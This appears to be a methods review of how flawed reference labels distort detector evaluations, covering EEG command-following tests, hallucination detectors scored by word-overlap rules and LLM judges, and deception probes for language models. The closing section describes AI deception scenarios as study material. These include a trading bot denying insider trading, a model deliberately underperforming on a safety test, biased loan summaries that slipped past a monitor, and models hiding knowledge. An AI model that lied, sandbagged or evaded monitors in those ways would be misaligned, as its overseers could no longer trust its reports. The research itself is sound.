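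Three of the ten analyses called clearly more than 5% of patients positive.

| Analysis | Meaning of a positive call | First patients | New patients | Coma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfine 2011 | Follows commands | 164 of 703 (23.3%) | 22.9% | 11.5% |
| du Bois 2026 | Qualifies for training with a brain-computer interface | 157 of 707 (22.2%) | 24.8% | 27.3% |
| Guger 2018 | Shows a distinguishable response | 117 of 850 (13.8%) | 12.5% | 14.0% |

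In the coma group, the du Bois rule gave a positive result for 29 of 83 patients whose brain activity was suppressed.

The other seven analyses classified between 0% and 6.9% of the first patients as positive. A low rate does not make an analysis useful, because the analysis may also miss real responses. One of the seven detected responses in only 9 of 47 awake stroke patients whom researchers had asked to imagine hand movements, although nobody could verify that all 47 had done so.

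Cruse's 2011 method, also among the seven, classified about 2% of patients as positive in new recordings, four times the 0.5% that its threshold implies. At that rate, three false positives among 16 patients would be very unlikely. But Cruse's patients had strong muscle interference that changed from block to block, which may be less common in ordinary recordings. Where a publication left a choice open, Gorenshtein and colleagues also used the option that gave the fewest positive results, so the true rate for the original analysis could be higher.

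### Repeated runs

The Guger rule has a high false-positive rate because its threshold is low. The patient feels vibrations at several places on the body and counts those at one of them. The program makes ten predictions, each with a 1 in 8 chance of being right by luck. The patient passes if more than 23% are correct, so three correct predictions are enough. Guessing would produce at least three about 12% of the time.

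The published rule allows two runs and accepts a positive result from either, and researchers have used up to seven. If f is the false-positive rate of one run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in k runs is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Runs | Expected, with f = 12% | Found in recordings without commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 22% | 24.5% |
| 7 | 59% | 62.9% |

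The figures for one and seven runs come from the same 639 patients, and the figure for two runs comes from a larger group of 841. After seven runs, the test had falsely detected command-following in nearly two-thirds of the patients, although nobody had given them any commands.

Doctors still have a good reason to repeat the test, because patients' awareness fluctuates, but each run then needs a stricter threshold. To keep the total false-positive rate at 5% over five runs, each run's rate can be only about 1%. Gorenshtein and colleagues found that this reduced the sensitivity of some analyses much more than others. At roughly that level, the Goldfine statistic still detected 95% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated imagery with rest. The Guger statistic detected 30% of runs in which volunteers counted touches on one fingertip, although it had detected 36 of 38 sessions with the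 published threshold and two runs.

### Random folds and repeated searches

The du Bois analysis searches many combinations of settings and compares the classifier's peak accuracy during the task with its peak before the task. Gorenshtein and colleagues reimplemented it from the published description and tested it on 200 recordings without commands, varying one choice at a time. It classified 96.0% of the patients as positive with random folds, 42.5% with folds that kept blocks together, and 14.0% with settings fixed in advance instead of chosen by a search. The published description does not specify which kind of fold to use.

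Part of the remaining excess may come from comparing a long task period with a short baseline, since the highest of many noisy values tends to be higher than the highest of a few. In the researchers' first version of the analysis, this comparison helped produce positive calls in 38.4% of recordings that were pure white noise.

The publication also describes a permutation test. Its success depended on both the folds and the search.

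| Recordings without commands that passed | Random folds | Folds by block |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test as literally described | 100% | 56.0% |
| Permutation test with the search repeated in every shuffle | 78.0% | 6.0% |

Only the version that kept blocks together and repeated the search came close to the intended 5%. With random folds, repeating the search did not bring the rate close to 5%, possibly because shuffling the labels removes the real schedule's link between labels and blocks.

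The du Bois rule determines who enters training, but its publication does not treat passing it as full proof of command-following. When Gorenshtein and colleagues' first version also required a significant permutation test, the share of patients called positive fell from 22.2% to 2.3%. Without the permutation test, a positive result is weak evidence. In recordings of stroke patients performing two imagery tasks, 86.9% of sessions met the rule with the true labels and 46.7% met it with random labels, so passing it would less than double the odds that the response was real.

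Changing the instruction at random from trial to trial, instead of in blocks, would stop slow drifts from lining up with the labels. Across the analyses, this gave false-positive rates of 3.6% to 6.0% in the hospital recordings. But it reduced detection of simulated responses in some analyses, by 17 to 57 percentage points for the Goldfine test. Nobody has established whether brain-injured patients could switch tasks that often.

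### Correcting the Goldfine test

The analysis with the most false positives among the first patients compares the strength of brain rhythms after a command with their strength at rest. It makes several estimates from the same few seconds of EEG, each weighting the signal differently, and wrongly treats them as independent. The analysis came from the researcher who led the 2013 reanalysis, and he had criticised the same flaw in Cruse's work.

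The test estimates its uncertainty with a *jackknife*, which leaves out one piece of data at a time and measures how much the result changes. Leaving out one estimate changes the result little when others from the same seconds remain, so the test underestimates its uncertainty. Gorenshtein and colleagues left out whole commands instead and found that the variance was typically 3.9 times what independent estimates would give, which makes the standard error about twice as large. They set this correction before applying it to new patients.

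| Recordings | Published test positive | Corrected test positive |
|---|---|---|
| New hospital patients, no commands | 22.9% | 0.8% |
| Coma after cardiac arrest, no commands | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Stroke patients, sham labels on rest periods | 2.5% | 0% |
| Stroke patients, imagery against rest | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Stroke patients, left-hand against right-hand imagery | 10.6% | 4.3% |

The correction removed nearly all the false positives and reduced sensitivity only slightly in the comparison of imagery with rest. If 15 of 100 unresponsive patients can follow commands, and the test is as accurate in this group as it was in the stroke patients, about 43% of positive results would be correct with the published version and about 95% with the corrected version.

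The published test was positive for only 2.5% of the stroke sessions with sham labels and for none of 500 white-noise recordings, so neither check would have exposed the problem. The error appears when the strength of the EEG signal fluctuates over time, so researchers need to measure the false-positive rate on recordings like those of the patients they intend to test.

The last row of the table concerns what the test detects. In most sessions, the EEG during the task differed from rest, but in a separate group of 47 stroke patients, the test could rarely tell which hand a patient was imagining moving. A difference from rest may therefore show only that the patient did something in response to the task, not that they imagined the movement. That may be enough for a doctor who wants to know whether the patient is conscious, provided the response was deliberate.

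Treating related estimates as independent makes positive results too common. This flaw does not undermine the 2013 comparison of imagery with rest, which used a very similar test, because that comparison found no positive results among the 16 patients.

### What the rates leave open

Gorenshtein and colleagues rebuilt most of the analyses from published descriptions. They did not use the manufacturers' software, and the original researchers did not review the code. Their two versions of the du Bois analysis classified 26.5% and 96.0% of the same patients as positive, and agreement between the versions was near chance (kappa 0.02). Their two versions of the Guger analysis classified 8.4% and 17.4% as positive (kappa 0.26). The rates therefore apply to particular programs, and laboratories that use the same methods may get higher or lower ones.

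The results do not show how many of the 60 patients in the multicentre study were false positives. Some of the study's EEG results came from comparing the strength of brain rhythms, as the Goldfine test does, but the centres used their own versions and corrected for multiple comparisons. Other EEG results came from machine learning. Gorenshtein and colleagues used the original code to run one such analysis, which Claassen's group had published in 2019. With this analysis, 6.9% of the first patients and 3.4% of the new ones tested positive, close to the intended 5%. Eleven of the 60 patients had only an MRI test, so errors in EEG analysis could not have affected their results.

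Recordings without commands also leave out one possible source of false positives, the brain's automatic responses to spoken words. Measuring their effect would require unresponsive patients who hear commands but cannot follow them. One approach would be to play the same instructions on the same schedule in a language the patient never learned, and count how often the analysis still finds a response.

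## Hallucination detectors scored by automatic labels

The EEG studies tested dozens or hundreds of patients, but researchers score detectors for language models on thousands of answers. People can't check that many, so a program usually assigns the reference labels.

A *hallucination* is a fluent but false statement by a language model. A typical test of a hallucination detector has three steps:

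1. A language model answers questions from a public dataset, which supplies a short reference answer to each.
2. An automatic rule compares each answer with the reference and labels it right or wrong. The rule may count shared words, or it may be another language model acting as a *judge*.
3. The detector scores each answer without seeing the reference, and researchers compute its AUROC against the labels.

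Some of the detectors are probes. Others are uncertainty scores, which are based on the assumption that a model is less certain when it makes something up. *Perplexity* measures how improbable the model's words were on average, according to the probabilities the model assigned them. *Semantic entropy* samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and measures how widely they spread across the groups. *Eigenscore* and *eRank* measure how varied the model's activations are.

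### Labels from word overlap

The most common overlap rule, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If the series has m words, the answer n and the reference r, the usual score is

F1 = 2m / (n + r).

Researchers often label an answer correct if this score is at least 0.3 or 0.5. Suppose the reference is "Abraham Lincoln" and the answer contains both words. With a cut-off of 0.3, an answer of 11 words passes (4/13, or 0.31) and an answer of 12 words fails (4/14, or 0.29), however accurate it is. The wrong answer "Mary Lincoln" passes with a score of 0.5.

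Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared both kinds of label with human judgement. Three people checked each of 200 answers that Mistral-7B, a small open model, had given to questions from Google searches. The study's reported rates imply the following counts.

| | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | Judge (GPT-4o-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers labelled wrong, of 70 | 67 | 67 |
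| Correct answers labelled wrong, of 130 | 100 | 24 |
| Kappa with the human labels | 0.14 | 0.72 |

Both rules caught nearly all the wrong answers, but the overlap rule also rejected most of the correct ones. One passage in the study describes the overlap rule as missing many hallucinations, but the study's figures contradict this.

These error rates do not apply to ordinary answers, because the researchers chose the 200 to represent conflicts between the two rules well. In every conflict one of the two labels must be wrong, so the sample probably contains more labelling errors than a random one would. The judge still does clearly better in the comparison.

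### Detectors that score higher on worse labels

Janiak and colleagues then scored six detectors against each set of labels. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B on the same search questions, along with each detector's correlation with answer length.

| Detector | AUROC, overlap labels | AUROC, judge labels | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Eigenscore | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
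| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.72 | 0.65 | −0.75 |
| LogDet | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first. Perplexity's score falls from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31%. The study reports this as a drop of 45.9%, which is relative to the lower score.

In 28 of the study's 36 comparisons, across two models and three datasets, the detector's AUROC was higher with the overlap rule's labels than with the judge's more accurate labels. If the rule's errors were independent of the detectors, its labels would pull every AUROC closer to 0.5 than the judge's labels do. The detectors must therefore share errors with the overlap rule or respond to the same thing it does.

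### Length as a shared influence

Answer length is the most obvious feature that could inflate a detector's agreement with overlap labels. In Janiak and colleagues' data, answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the 0.3 overlap cut-off, so they were labelled hallucinations whether or not they were true. A detector that gives long answers high scores will match these labels well, even if it cannot tell true answers from false ones.

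Some detectors produce scores that depend on the length of the answer by construction. One simple uncertainty score multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token. If every token has a probability of 95%, the product is 60% for an answer of 10 tokens and 13% for an answer of 40.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested this more widely. They scored eight detectors on four models and four datasets under seven labelling rules. The ranking of the detectors changed when only the labelling rule changed. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer did well under most of the rules based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when language models judged the answers.

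Four people also checked each of 450 answers in that study. The judges agreed most closely with these people, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that counts only the share of the reference's words found in the answer. Extra words don't lower the score in this version, so a model can pass by listing several guesses along with the right one.

Independent labelling errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, as Santilli and colleagues show in their appendix, so their statement that these errors leave it "noisy but unbiased" is incorrect. As in the tuberculosis case, the expected order of the detectors stays the same, but the differences between them shrink. If a quarter of the labels in each class are wrong, every difference is halved, and researchers need about four times as many answers to detect it.

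Janiak and colleagues changed answer length directly by repeating each answer's sentences, which adds words but no information. With four repetitions, the measured AUROC on the search questions rose from 0.85 to 0.96. They also showed the model five examples of short answers before each question. For eRank on Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the gap between overlap and judge labels from 0.13 to 0.03, as one would expect if the examples made the answers more like the references.

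Perplexity fits the explanation less well. It tended to be lower for Mistral's longer answers, which should have reduced its AUROC under the overlap labels, yet its AUROC fell the most when the labels changed. Either perplexity's relation to length differs between the study's prompting set-ups, or something else affects both perplexity and the overlap rule. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could do this, because they can make a model less certain and also reduce the overlap with the reference.

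### Whether length is a real signal

Answer length also predicted the judge's labels in Janiak and colleagues' study. For Mistral-7B, with examples in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.71 across three datasets. Semantic entropy scored 0.73, and the other four detectors in that comparison scored between 0.64 and 0.70.

Length's AUROC of 0.71 has two possible explanations. Wrong answers may really be longer, for example because a model that makes one mistake goes on to add others. Length would then be a crude but legitimate detector. Or the judge may wrongly reject long answers more often than short ones, in which case length and the judge share errors and the AUROC is too high.

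Santilli and colleagues found, by contrast, that length ranked last when judges supplied the labels. Their result does not settle the question, because they asked for a single brief sentence, which probably left detectors less variation in length to use. Scoring length against human labels would be a better test, because people can recognise a long answer as correct.

### True additions labelled as errors

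A judge can reject correct long answers simply by following its instructions. Many judges receive the question, the answer and a short reference, and must decide whether the reference supports the answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, separate two criteria that researchers often treat as one:

- *Reference faithfulness*: an answer is wrong if it contains any claim that the reference does not support.
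- *Factual correctness*: an answer is wrong if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference, or a specific claim, such as a date or name, that is false.

Take the question "What is the capital of France?", with the reference "Paris".

| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | right | right |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine | wrong | right |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | wrong | wrong |
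| Lyon | wrong | wrong |

The criteria differ only on the second answer, which adds something true. Faithfulness is the right criterion for a summary, which should not go beyond its source, but using it to score a detector of false statements is a criterion mismatch.

To measure the effect, Valjakka and colleagues collected three small models' answers to 300 questions, 900 answers in all. One person labelled every answer for factual correctness, looking up claims that the reference did not settle, and found 401 wrong. A second person independently labelled 300 of the 900 answers and agreed with the first on 271, a kappa of 0.81. If both people were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would be wrong about 5% of the time. Shared errors would make the true error rate higher.

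Seven language models then judged the same answers. The first set of instructions defined a hallucination as any claim that contradicted the reference or lacked support in it, and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. The second told the judge to count a detail missing from the reference as an error only if it was false. The table totals the study's counts across the three sets of answers.

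| Judge | Correct answers labelled wrong, first instructions | Second instructions | Wrong answers missed, first instructions | Second instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 12% | 4% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 34% | 13% | 12% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 19% | 12% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36% | 10% | 15% | 34% |
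| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 5% | 27% | 65% |

GPT-5.4 was one of the two most capable judges, but under the first instructions it rejected more correct answers than any other judge. Those instructions required judges to reject unsupported claims, so many of its "errors" came from correctly applying the wrong criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently applied the same instructions less strictly. The two judges gave similar results under the second instructions.

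The change did not help every judge. Llama-3-8B missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers under the second instructions, although it had passed a test on simple made-up cases. Passing such a test therefore does not guarantee that a judge will work on real answers.

The second instructions were also longer and laid out as a series of decisions, and this format alone might have helped. Valjakka and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5-mini the first criterion in the new layout and the second criterion in a short form. Only the criterion made a detectable difference. In another test, they removed the extra details from answers the judge had assessed under the first criterion, and the share of correct answers it rejected fell from 53% to 23%.

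Changing the cut-off of an overlap rule does not solve the problem. The ROUGE-L cut-offs that agreed best with the human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5, and their kappa was still only 0.40 to 0.48. A model trained to detect whether one text logically follows from another rejected 94% of the correct answers at its standard cut-off.

Human labels can also be based on the wrong criterion. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to ignore their own knowledge and judge whether each answer matched the reference in meaning. Extra details were acceptable unless they introduced a contradiction. If the reference was "Paris", an annotator following these rules could accept "Paris, founded in 1887", even though the date is false. The judges' good agreement with those annotators is therefore evidence that they can recognise answers that match the reference, but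 not that they can recognise true answers.

Valjakka and colleagues' labels are closer to what a hallucination detector needs, but they come mainly from one person. The annotators could use AI tools to help check facts, though not as the only basis for a label. If such a tool makes the same factual mistakes as a judge, the judge's agreement with the labels will be too high.

Better instructions do not fully remove the risk of shared errors either. Mistral-7B gave longer answers than the other two models. Under the second instructions, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 27% of Mistral's correct answers, compared with 12% of Llama's and 9% of Gemma's. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly rejected 16%, 10% and 7%, respectively. Mistral's answers may differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if even well-instructed judges reject long answers too often.

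### Two checks on probes

A probe's score can mislead even when the labels are accurate, so researchers also need to check what the probe adds to simpler information. A common way is to train one probe on the model's confidence and another on its confidence plus an internal signal. If the second predicts the model's mistakes better, researchers conclude that the signal contains extra information about them. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) examined this method. Its detectors predicted the mistakes of image classifiers, not language models, but the method is the same.

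Liang and colleagues kept the real confidence values and internal signals but replaced each label with one drawn at random, with a probability that depended only on the model's confidence. Confidence still predicted these sham labels, but the internal signal could add no further information. None of the 600 comparisons with a linear probe showed a gain from the signal, but 308 of 600 did with a probe that had one hidden layer and could learn curved boundaries.

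The cause was a setting in the training software that kept the version of each probe with the most correct yes/no calls on a validation set. The researchers scored the probes on the quality of their probabilities, which can differ widely between versions that make the same calls. On average, the software kept the confidence-only probe from the 18th pass through the data, but the version with the best probabilities came at the 56th. The setting hurt the probe with the extra signal much less, so that probe appeared to have more information.

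When the researchers selected versions of the same probes by their probabilities instead, false gains fell from 50 of 120 comparisons to none. When they replaced the internal signal with random numbers, the same change reduced false gains from 80 of 120 to none.

The repaired comparison avoided the false positives but was still insensitive. When Liang and colleagues planted a weak real signal, the comparison missed it in all 40 trials. A permutation test that shuffled the internal signal while preserving its estimated relation to the model's outputs detected the planted signal in 21 of the 40. If the repaired comparison finds no gain, that is therefore weak evidence that the internal signal contains no information.

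Someone testing a hallucination probe could use the same design for length by drawing sham labels that depend only on the length of each answer. If the probe appears to beat a length-only detector on these labels, the comparison is faulty.

The other check is to compare the probe with a simple rule on the real task. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* did this for models that write long solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers restarted the model from many points in each failed solution and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the one after which the model almost never succeeded, then tested whether a probe could find that step without the restarts.

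The competing rule used only the length of the solution to pick a step near the end. On a model with 4 billion parameters, a probe trained to find the failing step did not beat this rule in any of 10 runs, though the average of several probes did beat it under one of two training settings. On a model with 8 billion parameters, a different probe did worse than the rule in all five runs.

These results concern where a solution failed. On the easier question of whether the final answer was wrong, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead was larger than chance would explain, but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that it used internal information.

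### Noise in the calibration labels

Some developers report that their detectors tolerate wrong labels. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a detector that compares the model's uncertainty over each token with its usual uncertainty in correct answers. The detector estimates this usual uncertainty from answers that *calibration labels* mark as correct. The researchers flipped up to half of these labels at random, and the median AUROC over 80 experiments stayed at 0.653.

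Villani and colleagues left the test labels unchanged, as Engemann and colleagues did with their EEG classifier. The result therefore shows that the detector hardly needs calibration labels, and a second version that uses none confirms this by scoring the same. Villani and colleagues conclude that labels from a judge with an accuracy of 80% to 90% would not meaningfully degrade performance. The detector may indeed perform as well with such labels, but the measured AUROC would still suffer, because a judge, GPT-4.1-nano, also supplied the test labels.

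In the median experiment, the judge labelled 27% of answers as hallucinations. The table uses the AUROC rule to show the true AUROC that would produce a measured 0.653 at that rate if the judge's errors were random.

| Judge's accuracy | True AUROC |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.99 |

At 80%, about two-thirds of the answers labelled as hallucinations would actually be correct, so a nearly perfect detector would look mediocre. If the judge and the detector made some of the same errors, the true AUROC could be below 0.65. The measured AUROC alone therefore can't distinguish a weak detector from an excellent one.

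### Correcting a judge with a human sample

Researchers can narrow this range without checking every answer themselves. They let the judge label all the answers, have people label a random sample, and use the sample to estimate how often the judge is wrong. One approach puts the judge's estimated error rates into the correction formulas from the tuberculosis case. Another, which statisticians call *prediction-powered inference*, corrects the judge's average directly:

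corrected share wrong = share the judge labels wrong + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample,

where 1 means wrong and 0 means right. The first term uses every answer, so it is precise but may be biased. The second removes the bias, whatever its cause, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are accurate.

The uncertainty has two parts as well. If the judge labels N answers and people check n of them, with n much smaller than N, then

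variance ≈ (variance of the judge's labels) / N + (variance of the differences) / n.

Letting the judge label more answers reduces the sampling error, but not the uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates. That uncertainty is usually larger, and a researcher who treats the estimated rates as exact leaves it out.

For example, suppose a detector responds only to length. It gives a high score to the longer half of 10,000 answers and a low score to the rest, and 30% of the answers in each half are wrong, so its true sensitivity and specificity are both 50%. The judge misses 10% of the wrong answers in both halves, but it rejects 40% of the correct long answers and only 5% of the correct short ones. Suppose people check 200 random answers from each half and find exactly these rates.

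| | High detector score | Low detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Labelled wrong by the judge | 2,750 (55%) | 1,525 (30.5%) |
| Checked by people | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong answers the judge missed | 6 | 6 |
| Correct answers the judge rejected | 56 | 7 |
| Average difference, human − judge | −25 points | −0.5 points |
| Corrected share wrong | 30% | 30% |

The detector's sensitivity measured against the judge's labels is 2,750 / 4,275, or 64%. The corrected shares give 1,500 wrong answers in each half, so the corrected sensitivity is 50%.

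The correction works because it uses separate samples for high and low scores. Suppose the researcher pooled them instead. The judge would appear to reject 22.5% of correct answers, the average of 40% and 5%, and the formula for independent errors would then give

sensitivity = (0.775 × 5,000 − 2,250) / (4,275 − 0.225 × 10,000) = 1,625 / 2,025,

or 80%. The correction would have moved a worthless detector's score further from the truth. It subtracts too few of the judge's false alarms from the high-scoring answers and too many from the low-scoring ones. Overall error rates are enough only if the judge is equally accurate at every detector score, which is the independence assumption again.

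| Method | Estimated sensitivity | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 64% | ±1.4 |
| Corrected with overall error rates | 80% | ±7.1 |
| Corrected separately for high and low scores | 50% | ±6.6 |
| The same, with the judge's labels weighted | 50% | ±5.6 |
| The 400 human labels alone | 50% | ±7.5 |

The uncorrected estimate has by far the smallest margin, and its interval excludes the true value.

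The judge adds surprisingly little here. Among the low-scoring answers, where it is accurate, 200 human labels combined with the judge's are as informative as about 570 human labels alone. Among the high-scoring answers, its errors are so common that the simple correction is slightly less precise than using the human labels alone. The smaller margin in the fourth row comes from a refinement that weights the judge's labels by how closely they follow the human ones, so a poor judge has less influence.

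For AUROC, researchers can divide the detector's scores into more bands and sample answers from each. If they check a larger share of some bands than others, they have to weight the results to compensate, as in the polygraph designs that verify a random sample of suspects. They also have to weight a sample that favours conflicts between two labelling rules, such as Janiak and colleagues' 200 answers, before using it for a correction.

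Researchers should repeat the human check when they change the model that produces the answers. In Valjakka and colleagues' data, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected Mistral's correct answers three times as often as Gemma's, so error rates measured on one model's answers would give the wrong correction for the other's. The people who check the sample must also use the right criterion. If they reject every detail that the reference leaves out, the correction will move the result towards measuring faithfulness to the reference, and the interval will look just as trustworthy.

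## Probes for truth and deception in language models

With enough time, anyone can look up whether a language model's answer is true. It is harder to establish whether the model lied, because a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and deception also depends on what the speaker is trying to achieve. Researchers have trained probes to detect both truth and deception, and each study has had to decide what counts as an example.

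### A probe trained on instructions

Much of this work builds on a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain how to train it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026).

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
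3. Record the activations at every token of the reply except the last five.
4. Train a linear probe to predict which instruction came first.

Leaving out the last tokens stops the probe from using whether the finished statement is true. The training labels contain no errors, but like the labels in the EEG command-following tests, they record the instruction given, and the model didn't write the replies itself.

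The model wrote the test answers itself. In one scenario, it plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. A denial contradicts the earlier conversation, so it looks like a lie. In another scenario, the model has a reason to do badly on purpose in a safety test. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios like these.

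The probe also had clear failures. It sometimes flagged completely honest answers, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, so they may partly separate factual writing from invention. When Natarajan and colleagues trained the standard version on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, it scored only 0.374 on one part of the MASK benchmark. MASK uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say something else. An answer that contradicts the earlier belief counts as dishonest.

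Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out how well instructions can stand in for lies. If the two instructions are equally common, the label "told to deceive" matches "lied" in a share of cases equal to

½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive].

With lying rates of 5% and 70%, the labels would correctly indicate whether the model lied in 82.5% of cases. Jayabahu also inserted replies that gave no answer and so could not be lies, and probes still distinguished the two instructions. A high score on that task is therefore not evidence that a probe detects lying.

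### What the labels assume

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a detector of *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an answer as strategically deceptive, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what it wanted. The paper describes three ways such a label can be wrong.

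Misleading behaviour may be a reflex, as when an opossum plays dead and misleads predators without planning to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have a theory about its owner's beliefs, or may have learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter could test which is true by changing what the owner believes and watching whether the dog changes its approach.

The same question arises for a model trained to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and penalties for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not detect. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model acquired a habit of phrasing than that it planned this, but say that further experiments are needed to find out.

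The model may also be playing a part rather than trying to deceive anyone. In one MASK prompt, it is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with false assurances, which MASK would label dishonest, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist might when writing the scene.

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see each MASK prompt in ordinary use, and asked the same about prompts written by real developers. All the models except Gemma rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than the real prompts. Because a yes/no question about realism could itself suggest that a prompt was artificial, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to have written each prompt. It very often named an AI safety researcher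 or a machine-learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. This is evidence that Gemini can recognise the MASK prompts as artificial when asked, but not that it did so while answering them.

Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. By contrast, models playing MASK characters nearly always gave their real identity after being told they could stop role-playing. If Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake.

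Strict obedience to the system prompt could also explain why Gemini kept to its new identity. Smith and colleagues doubt this, because the effect disappeared when they told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. But an instruction to pretend, unlike a plain statement of identity, lets the model drop the identity on request, so the comparison doesn't fully separate a changed belief from obedience.

Smith and colleagues trace all three problems to a gap in the evidence. An observer who knows what an animal wants, such as food or safety, can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, both are uncertain, so many combinations of wants and beliefs explain the same behaviour. In a conversation, the model's only actions are its statements, and if two of them conflict, the observer still has to decide which one expresses the belief.

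### Other sources of labels

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. They think each is useful, but that none is enough.

| Source of labels | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Statements the model knows to be false | Easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes |
| Written reasoning that states an intention to deceive | Usually unambiguous | Deception without such reasoning counts as honesty |
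| Models fine-tuned to hold a belief or to lie | Researchers choose the belief | Training may change only what the model says |
| Apparent deception in realistic tasks | Actions can be evidence of beliefs | Each case has more possible explanations |
| Simple cases, in the hope that the detector generalises | Labels are easy to obtain | No confirmed strategic deception exists to test it on |

Written reasoning works best as a reference for deception in current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without spelling out a plan. It has the same limitation as confessions in polygraph research, because deceptive cases without a stated intention may differ from those with one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are deceptive and the model states its intention in 60 of them. If those 60 are the only answers labelled deceptive, a detector that recognises only stated intentions appears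 to have a sensitivity of 100%, but its true sensitivity is 60%. A perfect detector also finds the other 40, and each counts as a false alarm. Future models might reason without words or disguise what they write, and a detector that relies on stated intentions would miss their deception.

Fine-tuning can also make beliefs harder to verify. Researchers can try to implant a belief by training a model on invented documents in which a claim is true, but this doesn't always work, especially if the claim is implausible. If they then train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check whether it holds the belief by asking. They could choose a belief that they can check through its effect on other behaviour, such as one about the user's gender, but this limits which beliefs they can study.

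### Known falsehoods as a simpler target

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) takes the first approach. It counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, so a researcher doesn't have to establish why the model said it. Smith and colleagues see a further advantage in that deception requires the ability to knowingly say something false. They also suggest that someone who suspected a misleading answer could ask follow-up questions and use a detector of known falsehoods on the replies, which might expose deception that relied on omission.

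Results so far are uneven. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested a linear probe on four parts of the benchmark after training it on other examples of honest and deceptive answers. The table gives the probe's AUROC at a layer two-thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the same part and tested on the other half, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the answer had been deceptive.

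| What counts as a lie | Trained on other data | Trained on the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Making a false claim about itself, such as being human, when told to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender after training to know it and keep it secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it had answered correctly elsewhere | 0.31 | 0.82 |
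| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous that it does know | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Independent errors in the test labels pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so they could not produce an AUROC of 0.13 unless most of the labels were wrong. The probe must have responded to something negatively correlated with the labels. It might, for example, have learned to treat cautious refusals as honest.

The 0.95 in the last row is also ambiguous. If the model knows nearly all the answers, nearly every denial of knowledge is a lie and nearly every admission is honest. A probe could therefore score well just by recognising denials, and it would then misclassify truthful ones.

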